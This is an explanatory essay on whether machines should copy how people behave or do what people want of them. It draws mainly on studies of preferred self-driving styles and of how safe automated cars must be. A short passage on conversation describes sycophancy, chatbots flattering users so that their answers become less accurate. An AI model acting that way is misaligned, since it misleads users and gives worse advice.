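# When People Want Machines to Behave Differently From People

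## What people do, what they want from a machine, and how machines learn from either

People often want a machine to behave differently from how they do. They may want it to drive more gently, take fewer risks, treat people more evenly, or talk differently. But engineers build many machines by recording what people do and training the machines to do the same. In these cases, a machine that copies people perfectly will not behave as they want.

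A person who drives close to the car in front may, as a passenger, grab the door handle and press an imaginary brake pedal when somebody else follows just as closely. Both the close following and the discomfort are common. A quarter of the drivers surveyed for Highways England's *Driving isn't a game* admitted to driving too close to the car in front. *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange, 2020) surveyed 119 people around Würzburg, Germany, about riding in the front passenger seat. Of these, 88% had felt uncomfortable there at least once, and the reason they gave most often was that the driver followed too closely. Different people answered the two surveys, so the results don't show how many drivers belong to both groups, but belonging to both would not be unusual.

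Suppose this driver buys a self-driving car, and the manufacturer sets its following distance from records of the owner's driving. The car will then keep a following distance that the owner hates as a passenger.

### Four things that can come apart

Separating four notions helps explain what went wrong. The table defines them and shows how an invented driver's following distance differs for each. The distance is measured in seconds, from when the car in front passes a lamp post to when the car behind reaches it.

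| Notion | Meaning | How to find it | Invented driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own behaviour | What a person in fact does in a situation | Instruments in the car | 1.0 s |
| Believed behaviour | What the person thinks they do in that situation | A question after the drive | 2.0 s |
| Wanted machine behaviour | What the person would choose for a machine to do in that situation | The setting they pick as a passenger | 1.5 s |
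| Endorsed machine behaviour | What they would still want from the machine after learning its effects and thinking it over | The same choice, after a lesson on stopping distances and some time to reflect | 2.5 s |

Call the difference between own behaviour and wanted machine behaviour the gap. For this driver it is half a second.

Real drivers misjudge their own following distance. Taieb-Maimon and Shinar (2001), in *Minimum and comfortable driving headways*, asked people to follow a lead car on the road at 50 to 100 km/h, keeping either the smallest safe distance or a comfortable one. A sizeable share kept distances too short for their own reaction times, and the people who followed closest were not the ones who braked fastest. Drivers estimated their distance much more accurately in metres or car lengths than in seconds, which they greatly overestimated. A driver who sincerely reports a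 comfortable two-second gap may therefore be keeping a shorter one.

The gap between how people behave and how they want a machine to behave can also be small. In the experiment behind the US Federal Highway Administration's *Preferred Following Distance as a Function of Speed* (2022), 24 people drove a route near Washington, D.C. twice, once by hand and once with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead. The cruise control was on its closest setting. Drivers rated its distance comfortable in 584 of 804 ratings, and it resembled the distance they kept by hand. In most of the other ratings, they said it was too long, especially at higher speeds, even though at most speeds the group left slightly more room by hand than the machine did. But the drivers rated only one setting, and the distance they found comfortable may not be the one they would have chosen from several.

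People can be wrong about what they want from a machine, as well as about what they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they preferred help with. The table therefore defines wanted machine behaviour by what a person would choose rather than by how they explain the choice, since the explanation is less reliable.

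The behaviour people want and the behaviour they endorse differ most visibly in conversation. Someone with a weak business plan may prefer the chatbot that praises it most, then wish a year later, after losing their money, that it had been blunt. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with or flatters a user in ways that make its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Developers try to serve more than what the user wants in the moment. Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes helpfulness as care for the user's "deep interests and intentions" rather than as pleasing the user.

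Endorsement is harder to pin down than the other three notions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a close relative, "reflective endorsement", as the degree to which a person still supports what happened when they judge it from their later preferences, so the answer depends on how much later they judge it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older research on judgement to argue that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences while they reflect, rather than just correcting errors in a wish they already had. A first-time passenger in a driverless car may have no settled wish about how closely it should follow other cars until someone asks.

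### The matching assumption

The car that copied its owner rests on an argument of three lines:

1. A machine should do what its user wants.
2. What the user does shows what the user wants.
3. So the machine should learn from what the user does.

The matching assumption is the premise that a person's own behaviour shows how they want a machine to behave. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that earlier work on teaching cars a driving style relied on this assumption. They stated it explicitly and tested it in a simulator, where people tended to prefer a gentler style than their own.

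The assumption has some basis. Basu and colleagues themselves point to back-seat drivers, who seem to want whoever is at the wheel to drive as they would. Economics also lends it some support by separating stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. As *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises the distinction, reports lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while choices reflect real constraints and trade-offs. That seems like a reason to trust data on how people drive over what they say they want.

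But the tailgater's record reveals a preference about how to drive. The setting the tailgater picks in an automated car is also a choice that trades room against time, and it reveals a preference about how to be driven. The matching assumption requires inferring the second preference from the first, and the contrast between words and deeds does not justify that inference. There is reason to doubt it in advance, because people treat machines and people differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reviews research finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after equivalent failures.

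In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should have no objective except to realise human preferences, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about these. The wording resembles lines 1 and 2, but the principle is much broader than the matching assumption and would still stand if that assumption failed. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as behaviour, so the machine should also learn from a passenger who tells the car to drop back. The matching assumption takes only how a person performs a task as the guide to how a machine should perform it.

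There are two real objections to line 1. "What its user wants" could mean several things, and Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an AI system aligned with a person's instructions would differ significantly from one aligned with their revealed preferences, their ideal preferences or their interests. Other people also have a stake, such as the driver in front. But someone can accept line 1 without reservation and still doubt line 2.

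### Coffee and shaky hands

The matching assumption still holds despite some differences between what a person does and what they want a machine to do. For example, a person who drinks coffee every morning wants a household robot to fetch coffee, not to drink it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example against a naive scheme in which a robot observes a human, works out what the human values, and adopts those values as its own. The paper proposes instead that the robot's objective be fixed as serving the human, and that the robot use its observations only to learn what would serve them. The human and the robot then share a goal but play different parts in reaching it. This works for coffee because the person's drinking it is sound evidence that they want it.

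The same repair does not work for the tailgater. The car's software records the owner's driving, infers that the owner values short following distances, and tailgates on the owner's behalf. The car is serving the right person, but it has learned from misleading evidence. We should therefore compare a person doing a job with a machine doing the same job for that person's benefit, and the gap is whatever difference remains.

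Lack of skill is another reason people can seem to want a machine to behave differently from people when they don't. A driver whose steering wobbles would like the machine to hold a straighter line, but they would hold one themselves if they could. Russell gives an example from chess, where the loser made a mistake somewhere, and a machine that treated every move as perfectly rational might conclude that the loser preferred to lose.

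Basu and colleagues wanted to show people their own driving without letting them recognise it, but the simulator's over-sensitive steering had left telltale jitter. So they smoothed the sideways wobble on the expressway stretches, by 15% in the one example they give, and kept the distances between cars as they were. They did this to disguise the driving, but it also separated skill (the wobble) from style (the distances). They write that a car should borrow its user's style, "though not the imperfections".

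A rough test is whether the person would act differently if they had the skill to. The wobbler would, but the tailgater can already lift a foot off the accelerator and doesn't. The test is harder to apply to drivers who misjudge distance, since someone who means to leave two seconds and leaves one has partly a skill problem. Training can show how much of the problem is skill. Maimon (2007), in *Learning headway estimation in driving*, found that drivers were poor at judging following distance, improved significantly after one trial with feedback, and kept the improvement for at least the month of the study. If training brings the distance a driver keeps into line with the distance they want a machine to keep, the difference was a matter of skill, and any difference that remains is the gap proper.

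### How machines learn from people

Engineers have several routes from people to a machine's behaviour, and these lean on the matching assumption to very different degrees.

Imitation learning relies most heavily on the assumption that people want a machine to behave as people do. The engineer collects demonstrations, which are records of human behaviour used to teach a machine, whether or not anyone meant them as lessons. For a car, these might be the steering and braking of many drivers, along with what each driver could see. Training then adjusts the machine until it acts as people did in the same situations. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. This process doesn't measure whether anyone liked the braking, and if the drivers tailgate, a machine that imitates them more accurately will reproduce their tailgating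 more closely. Hiring expert drivers removes some of the inconsistency but keeps the assumption. Basu observes in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* that developers then take it for granted that the experts' demonstrations represent optimal driving.

Language models start out in much the same way. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict mostly human-written text, word by word. The text is a huge collection of demonstrations, from forum quarrels to textbooks, and hardly any of the writers had a machine in mind. A developer who released the model as an assistant at this point would be making a similar assumption about all of these writers. Developers train the model further, but pretraining has lasting effects. Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training.

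Post-training covers the later stages, which use examples, ratings and written principles to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. The matching assumption mostly no longer applies here. People who write example answers write what an assistant ought to say, which may look nothing like their own emails. In the common method that Anthropic describes, paid raters choose between two outputs, and a rater can prefer the more patient one without being a patient person. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, human answers and ratings were the only workable material until better models made cheaper machine-generated data possible. Anthropic has since trained Claude on model-written documents about its constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. This kind of training starts from someone's view of how an AI should act, usually a rater's or a developer's,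 which users may or may not share.

Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from what they do. A reward function is a numerical score of outcomes or actions that represents what is wanted, and the algorithm looks for one that would explain the recorded behaviour. From the tailgater's trips, it might infer a high value on arriving early and a low one on keeping clear of other cars. The machine then plans its own actions to score well, so it can handle roads the driver never saw and need not reproduce the wobble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the method assumes the observed person acts optimally, or nearly so, and that many different reward functions usually fit the same record. Looser versions allow for error by treating better actions as more likely than worse ones, but not certain. This accounts for a driver who occasionally drifts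 too close, but does little for one who follows closely every morning, because a real preference for short distances would produce the same behaviour. The matching assumption enters when the engineer gives the machine the inferred reward function as a description of what its user wants.

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them, through comparisons, ratings, settings or written instructions. In Basu's version, a passenger sees pairs of driving trajectories, says which is better, and is sometimes asked why. This requires no assumption about how the passenger drives, but it does require people to convey what they want, and how well they do so depends on how they are asked. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences better through choices than through written prompts.

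Asking also takes time, and in a car it can mean sitting through driving styles one dislikes. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) reduces both problems by using a "virtual decision maker", built from real human driving data, to guide which styles the passenger tries. In simulation, this procedure settled on a style faster than existing ones and tried fewer unsuitable styles. The human driving data provides a first guess, which can be revised using the passenger's answers.

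## Driving style: how people drive and how they want to be driven

Researchers have tested the matching assumption in cars by recording how people drive and then driving them around in several styles. The results conflict, but engineers still build on the assumption. In *STAGE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method that lets a user set a car's driving style with a single number, yet they assume people will expect the car to drive much as they do. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) treats the same assumption as a limitation of earlier work on adaptive cruise control, and cites research on both sides. In some studies drivers preferred a style like their own, and in others all of them preferred a gentler one. The paper also criticises developers for usually checking how closely a personalised system copies the owner's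 recorded driving, and not whether the owner likes the result. Such a test cannot detect a difference between how owners drive and how they want to be driven.

Most of this research places driving style on a single scale from defensive to aggressive. Defensive drivers keep long gaps and brake and turn gently, while aggressive drivers keep short gaps and manoeuvre hard. An aggressive driver in this sense may not be angry or break any law. People also want automated cars to crash less often than human drivers do, but this is separate from style, because two cars with the same crash rate can feel very different to ride in.

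### Fifteen students and four styles

Basu and colleagues brought 15 students into a simulator twice. On the first visit, each student sat at a gaming wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen, practised until it felt like their everyday driving, and then drove a 9.6-mile course. On the second visit, they were passengers. A simulated self-driving car took them through four situations from the course, each in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. Nobody told them that their own driving was among the four. To keep them from recognizing it, the researchers smoothed out the wobble in the driving, changed the scenery, and shuffled the order of the situations. After each ride, the students rated its comfort and safety, how much they would want that style for everyday use, and how similar it was to their own driving.

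To compare styles, the researchers gave each one a defensiveness score. They took measurements such as the distance to the car in front, the point where braking began and the speed through a turn, put them on a common scale, and averaged them. Overall, 13 of the 15 students scored between the aggressive car and the defensive car.

The driving style that students rated highest for everyday use was, on average, more defensive than their own (p = .0121).

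The students were also poor at recognising their own driving style. In each situation, between 46% and 67% of them failed to pick it out. The score of the style they thought was theirs correlated only weakly with the score of their actual driving (r = .40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But in each situation, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and the scores of those two styles correlated at r = .86. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

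The .86 correlation may also have arisen because students who enjoyed a ride decided for that reason that it resembled their own driving. They rated each ride's appeal and its similarity to their driving in the same interview. If their enjoyment shaped their similarity ratings, asking people how they drive would be a poor way to find out how they want to be driven. The researchers did ask the students beforehand how adventurous they were as drivers, and the average answer fell near the middle of the scale, but the correlation is based on the ratings they gave after the rides.

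Evidence from real roads also suggests that people's beliefs about their driving only weakly match how they drive. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 German drivers fill in a questionnaire about their driving style and then drive a car fitted with sensors. Their answers were only modestly related to how they drove, mostly to how hard and how abruptly they accelerated.

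The gap varied across students and situations. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four situations. The difference was significant in only two: changing lanes around a slow car while another came up fast, and stopping at a light before turning left. When the car in front slowed down and nothing was coming up fast behind, students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had driven even more defensively than the defensive car they were offered, and they preferred that car's style to their own. One said of a replay of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

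This reversal shows how offering only a few driving styles can affect the result. If a driver is more defensive than every alternative, any other style they choose will be more aggressive than their own, and the reverse is true for a driver who is more aggressive than every alternative. The experiment could show that a student's own style was often not the best available, but it could not find the style the student actually wanted, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge.

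The p-value also makes the result look more certain than it is. It comes from about 60 comparisons made by only 15 people, roughly four each. The test counted every comparison as separate evidence, although four answers from one cautious person are weaker evidence than one answer from each of four people. The simulator also stood still, so passengers could see a hard stop but not feel it.

### Passengers of their own steering

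*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a complete car cabin on a moving platform, so that people felt the bends in the road. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 32. They drove a digital copy of a real country road, five kilometres long, with more than 30 bends and four oncoming lorries. The researchers told them this drive was for getting to know the route, but secretly recorded their steering.

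The participants then rode along the same road in four styles, in clear weather and in rain. One style replayed their own steering, and another kept to the centre of the lane throughout. The other two used settings based on measurements of real drivers. The passive style, from the gentle end of the range, cut corners very little and moved about 20 centimetres aside for an oncoming lorry. The sporty style, from the other end, cut corners much more and barely moved for lorries. The table gives average ratings out of ten, with higher numbers always better.

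| Style | Comfort | Satisfaction | Relaxation | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 8.62 | 8.44 |
| Lane-centred | 7.92 | 7.94 | 7.79 | 8.01 |
| Own steering, replayed | 7.06 | 6.96 | 7.05 | 7.98 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 5.60 | 6.84 |

People found the passive style clearly more comfortable, satisfying and relaxing than a replay of their own driving. They also disagreed more about the replay, which makes sense because each person's replay was different. Only 18% clearly recognised the driving as their own, while 59% noticed some resemblance and 23% noticed none.

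This is good evidence that people don't automatically enjoy being driven the way they drive, but weaker evidence about driving style. The participants had only steered, while software controlled the speed, so the experiment doesn't show how closely people want to follow other cars. The passive car also took bends more slowly to keep the sideways force lower, so it differed from the others in speed as well as in the line it took.

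Some of the 1.34-point comfort gap between the passive style and the replay may also reflect skill. Half the participants had never used a driving simulator, and the researchers replayed their steering exactly, whereas Basu's team had smoothed it. Participants who disliked the replay as passengers may have disliked clumsy steering that they would also have wanted to avoid as drivers. They rated the lane-centred car more reliable than their own steering even though it made no allowance for lorries, which hints that they valued steadiness. But steadiness can't explain the whole gap, because they also found the passive car more comfortable than the lane-centred one.

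Comfort in the sporty car fell from 6.25 in clear weather to 5.34 in rain, while comfort with the replay rose from 6.94 to 7.18. Haselberger and colleagues suspect that people had steered more carefully in the rain and so received a gentler replay, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

### Tuning the car by hand

Offering people a fixed set of driving styles doesn't show what they would choose if they could adjust the car themselves. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people first drove a motorway route by hand in a moving simulator. An automated system then drove, and each participant adjusted its style on a touchscreen until it felt comfortable and acceptable.

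The tuned car drove more slowly than its user had, left longer gaps, kept closer to the middle of the lane and changed its acceleration less abruptly. Shah and colleagues report these shifts whether the person had driven conservatively or aggressively, and conclude that people favour a more cautious machine.

But some of that caution came from the machine rather than from people's choices. The paper's text lists acceleration, lane changing, overtaking, following distance and how steady the speed is among the things users could adjust. Its picture of the control panel shows only three settings: how close to get to a slower car before overtaking, how much sideways acceleration to allow, and how far ahead to be before moving back in. Neither list includes the car's position within its lane, so the more central position came from the controller. Some of the smoothness probably did too, since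 software doesn't make the small, needless pedal movements that people make.

For speed and following distance, it is harder to separate what participants chose from how the car drove by default. The settings had some effect, since some participants ended up with brisker cars than others, but there is no baseline to compare them with. If the untouched car already drove more slowly than people do, a participant who left the settings alone would appear to have chosen a slower car. A cleaner test would first make sure that the panel allowed people to reproduce their own driving if they wanted to, then compare each person's final settings with the factory ones.

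The paper also makes a stronger claim, that people's choices for the machine were often "inversely related" to their own driving, which suggests that fast drivers wanted slow cars and slow drivers wanted fast ones. The claim rests on cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers and is negative when they point in opposite directions. This measure could mislead. In an invented example, three people drive at 125, 130 and 135 km/h by hand and set the car to 105, 110 and 115 respectively. Measured from the average of all six speeds, 120, every manual speed is positive and every automated speed is negative. Each person's two numbers therefore have opposite signs, even though the fastest driver chose the fastest car. If the researchers measured both kinds of driving from a shared average, a general shift towards caution would produce the negative values without any inverse relation between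 people's driving and their wishes.

### When people prefer their own style

In a University of Leeds simulator study, people rated a replay of their own driving more favourably than the other automated controllers they tried. For *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022) had 24 people drive a simulated route through towns and countryside, then ride along it under each controller. The participants didn't know that one of the rides was a replay of their own drive. Whenever they heard a beep, they pressed one button if the car's behaviour felt safe, natural and comfortable, and another if it didn't.

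The replay received the most approving presses and the fewest disapproving ones. It averaged 0.70 approving presses per situation, significantly more than the 0.56 for a fast controller modelled on other drivers. Its lead over a slower controller built in the same way was not significant. The overall comparison excluded a conventional lane-tracking controller, which couldn't get around parked cars and so had skipped those stretches.

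The replays averaged 20.6 metres per second, close to the fast controller's 21.1 and well above the slow one's 18.5, and they had the most abrupt sideways movements of any controller in the experiment. Passengers did not like the slow controller best, so gentleness alone doesn't explain their preferences. People may care more about where a car slows down than about its average speed, and a replay slows down wherever that person felt the need to.

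The slow controller was gentle in some ways, but it drove closer to the edge of the road, and people objected to it more when passing kerbs or parked cars. The experiment didn't include a car that was slow, kept well clear of obstacles and steered smoothly. It also couldn't test following distance, because the simulated roads had no other moving traffic.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center found a similar but limited preference for one's own style. In Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016), *Should my car drive as I do?*, drivers returned for a second experiment in an automated car, and most preferred their own style or one close to it. But all of them disliked styles that combined small safety margins with hard acceleration, so anyone who drove that way must have wanted the car to drive differently from how they did. In a related study, *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 people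 compared their own style with four typical ones derived from recorded driving. Many liked their own, though not in every situation, and some of the typical styles appealed to the great majority.

The gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven should be widest among assertive drivers. In *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles*, Yusof and colleagues (2016) report that these drivers may not want a car to drive the way they do. On the test track, participants generally preferred the defensive style.

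In one experiment, the gap reversed among older drivers. Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) found that drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster driving, according to *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022). Older people may drive slowly to allow for their slower reactions, which a machine doesn't need to do. If so, this is a difference in skill, like the shaky steering, and a reason for the machine to drive faster than they do.

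### Trust, and what surveys can measure

Surveys link trust to the gap between how people drive and how they want to be driven. *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (Craig and Nojoumian, 2021) asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. Answers scored 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for aggressive, such as driving more than 5 mph over the limit on a highway. People's own driving averaged 0.482, and the driving they expected from the car averaged 0.381. The difference was larger among women (0.470 against 0.336) than among men (0.497 against 0.439).

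Among people who said they trusted or somewhat trusted self-driving cars, the difference was not significant, and Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. That goes a little further than the result, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when the group is small. But a survey about speed is consistent with their conclusion. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* asked people how fast they would drive in various road, weather and traffic conditions, and how fast they would want an automated car to go. Overall, they wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would. The least trusting people wanted it to go slower, while the most trusting wanted almost exactly their own speed.

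If trust closes the gap, the gap may shrink as automated cars become familiar. These surveys can't show that, because they compare different people at one point in time. People who trust machines may already have been different kinds of drivers.

The surveys also measure how people think they drive, not how they actually drive. Suppose a trusting driver believes they do 60 mph on a road and wants the car to do 60 as well. If they actually do 66, the survey would record a match, but a car that copied them would go faster than they want. The match among trusting people is therefore consistent with the result for Basu's students, who wanted the style they believed was theirs.

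The rest of Craig and Nojoumian's respondents don't fit that pattern, since they wanted a car to drive even more gently than they believed they drove themselves. This may be because they were picturing an unproven machine on a busy road, whereas a passenger in a simulator rates a ride that has just ended safely.

### Human-like and machine-like

Preferring human-like driving is different from preferring one's own driving style, though the two can look alike. Peng and colleagues tested the first preference by having 24 people ride with three controllers on a simulated British road. Two controllers replayed the recorded drives of a defensive driver and an aggressive driver, neither of whom was among the 24. The third was a neural network, which Peng and colleagues describe as machine-like.

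Participants found the defensive human's driving the most comfortable by a wide margin. The aggressive human scored only slightly better than the network on comfort ratings during the drive, and no better on the overall rating afterwards. So this experiment is strong evidence that people prefer a gentle human driver to a machine-like one, but hardly any evidence that they prefer human driving in general.

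The network is also an unusual example of a machine driver. The researchers trained it to imitate the driving of ten people, and they acknowledge that this was little data and that they tuned the rest of the system by hand. Its speed rose and fell more often than the defensive driver's. The passengers may have disliked it because it imitated human driving poorly, and a more polished machine could have done better.

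The researchers told everyone to rate a driving style as natural if it was "closest to your own driving". People who scored high on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive style about as natural as the defensive one, but much less comfortable. Unlike Basu's students, they separated how much a style felt like their own from how comfortable it was. There were only 11 of them, though, and "natural" again records what people believe about their driving.

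### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the alternatives each experiment compared with a person's own driving style. In the country-road experiment, participants preferred a car that was gentle in bends and made room for lorries to a replay of their own driving. At Leeds, participants preferred the replay to a car that took bends too fast and another that drove too near the kerb. The same person could produce both results if they like a well-designed gentle car best, their own driving next, and a badly fitting car least. The country-road experiment offered all three, if the sporty car counts as badly fitting, and the average ratings followed that order. The Leeds experiment had no well-designed gentle car, so people's own driving could rank first.

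The studies also count matches differently. The German Aerospace Center's result combined people who preferred their own style with people who preferred a similar one. In Basu's comparison, any difference in style produced a difference in score. A driver who picks a style slightly gentler than their own would count as evidence for matching in the first study and for a gap in the second.

Basu and colleagues found that the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred changed significantly from one traffic situation to the next. An experiment on a road without other cars can't detect a dislike of tailgating. The gap also depends on how people already drive, because gentle drivers have little room to want something gentler. An experiment with mostly careful drivers could find no gap on average even if every tailgater among them had a large one.

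Overall, the evidence suggests that many people want an automated car to drive slightly more gently than they do, while a minority want it to match their own style or drive faster. It doesn't support a single figure for the size of the difference. The most consistent finding is that people dislike very aggressive driving, including some who find it familiar. A car that copies its owner's driving can still be better than one with a generic style that doesn't suit the road, which is one reason some engineers prefer to start from the owner's style and learn how far to depart from it.

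### On public roads

Companies that put automated cars on public roads also have to satisfy people outside the car. In February 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its experimental driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could roll through stop signs. According to the recall report, the car could carry on at up to 5.6 mph through a junction where every road had a stop sign if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same when a junction looks empty. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature, but agreed to switch it off with a software update after meeting the US road safety regulator.

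The recall shows a regulator refusing to allow a machine a habit that is common among people. It doesn't show that Tesla's customers wanted their cars to stop fully, since Tesla had let owners select driving profiles that mentioned rolling stops. One difference is that a driver who rolls through a stop sign makes a small decision that the police will usually miss, while a company that programs the same behaviour has decided in advance, and in writing, to break a traffic law in thousands of cars.

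Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had the opposite problem. Its cars had a reputation for hesitating and giving way for so long that they held up traffic. In late 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. A passenger looking at their phone may not mind waiting an extra ten seconds for a gap, but the driver behind may mind a great deal. In the experiments on driving style, researchers questioned only the person inside the car.

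## Safety and harm: the standards people set for machines

People outside a car have far more at stake when it crashes than when it hesitates. Machines that can injure people raise three questions that are easy to confuse: how rarely the machine must cause accidents, whom it should harm if it can't avoid harming somebody, and how much people blame it afterwards. Engineers can learn from the first two answers how people want the machine to behave. Blame is a poorer guide, because people may blame a machine for a death even if they would have disliked the alternative just as much.

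### Four or five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about the traffic risks they would accept. One group considered traffic with human drivers, and the other imagined a future in which self-driving vehicles did all the everyday driving. Everyone saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how acceptable each was. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers, showing how acceptance fell as the risk rose, and compared the death rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept. The results implied that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, or to cause 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

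In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed the Chinese answers about lesser harms. The table gives the average ratio for each kind of harm. A ratio of 4 means that people wanted self-driving vehicles to pose a quarter of the risk they would accept from human drivers.

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
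| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

These ratios compare two sets of answers, and neither set matches real road death rates. Half of the Koreans would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human drivers, but the real rate was 8.5. The risk that half of them would accept from self-driving cars was 38 times lower than that real rate. In China, the equivalent risk was 376 times lower than the real rate there. Liu and colleagues warn that people struggle with very small numbers. That difficulty affects answers about both kinds of car, so the ratio between the answers is probably more reliable than the comparison with real death rates.

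An older method in risk research would have given a different standard. It assumes that society has already balanced the risks and benefits of its existing technologies about right, so a new technology is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than an existing one with similar benefits. This resembles the matching assumption applied to a whole society, because it uses the risks people already live with to determine what they would accept from a machine. By that reasoning, a self-driving car as safe as today's drivers would be acceptable, but the surveys suggest that most people disagree.

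In a further experiment in South Korea, 120 young people imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated their willingness to ride in it at 5.58 out of 10, not significantly below the 6.04 that an earlier group gave an average human taxi driver. A self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored 4.64. People still felt more fear and dread about the safer taxi than about the human driver.

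### Demanding more of a machine than of a chauffeur

People can want a machine to crash less often than human drivers do without holding it to a different standard, because drivers also want to crash less often themselves. Lack of skill is part of what stops them, as with the driver whose steering wobbles. A better test is whether people would demand the same safety from another person driving them.

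Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be before they would take it. Half considered a self-driving car, and the other half considered an Uber or Lyft driver whose safety record the company had calculated. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. When both avoided 75% or 90% of average drivers' accidents, fewer people would accept a self-driving car than a human driver.

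In a later experiment, 1,925 participants gave the minimum safety standard as a rank among drivers. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. These figures can't be converted into "four to five times as safe", because a rank doesn't measure how many crashes separate two drivers. They do show a double standard that skill can't explain, since participants set both standards on the same scale.

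A few people set a lower safety standard for self-driving cars than for human drivers. In a survey of 896 Americans, 19 would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked at the bottom for safety, while only one would have accepted a human driver that unsafe. Shariff and colleagues suspect that some of these people were enthusiasts who would enjoy the ride whatever the car's safety record.

People's opinion of their own driving seemed to explain much of the demand for safer machines. In the survey of 1,745 people, the median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That survey's scale didn't let anyone rate themselves worse than average. The survey of 896 people did, and its median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. People who thought they were safer drivers demanded safer machines. This would be sensible if they were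 right about themselves, because an excellent driver would be less safe handing over to a mediocre machine. Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern in driving style, with students wanting the car to drive as they believed they drove.

But lowering people's ratings of their own driving did not significantly change how safe they wanted self-driving cars to be. In the experiment with 1,925 people, half first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. They placed their own safety at the 61st percentile on average, against the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less from human drivers. If people used their own supposed skill as the standard for self-driving cars, lowering their self-ratings should have lowered that standard too. Perhaps people who choose high numbers for themselves choose high numbers for everything, or perhaps a short lesson is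 too weak to affect how people feel about machines.

Distrust may also explain why people demand so much safety from machines. Someone who doubts a safety figure can protect themselves by asking for a better one, and would ask for less if they believed the figure. When Liu and colleagues told students in China and South Korea that a self-driving car was exactly as safe as the average driver, the students trusted it less than a human taxi driver with the same record. This lower trust statistically accounted for their lower willingness to accept the car's risks. The students answered both questions in one sitting, so the result can't show that distrust came first.

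### Whether people would stand by these demands

Setting a very high safety standard for self-driving cars may lead to more deaths. A RAND Corporation report, which Shariff and colleagues discuss, estimated that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more American lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Survey respondents who asked for 90% may not have known this, and they might endorse a different standard after learning the effects.

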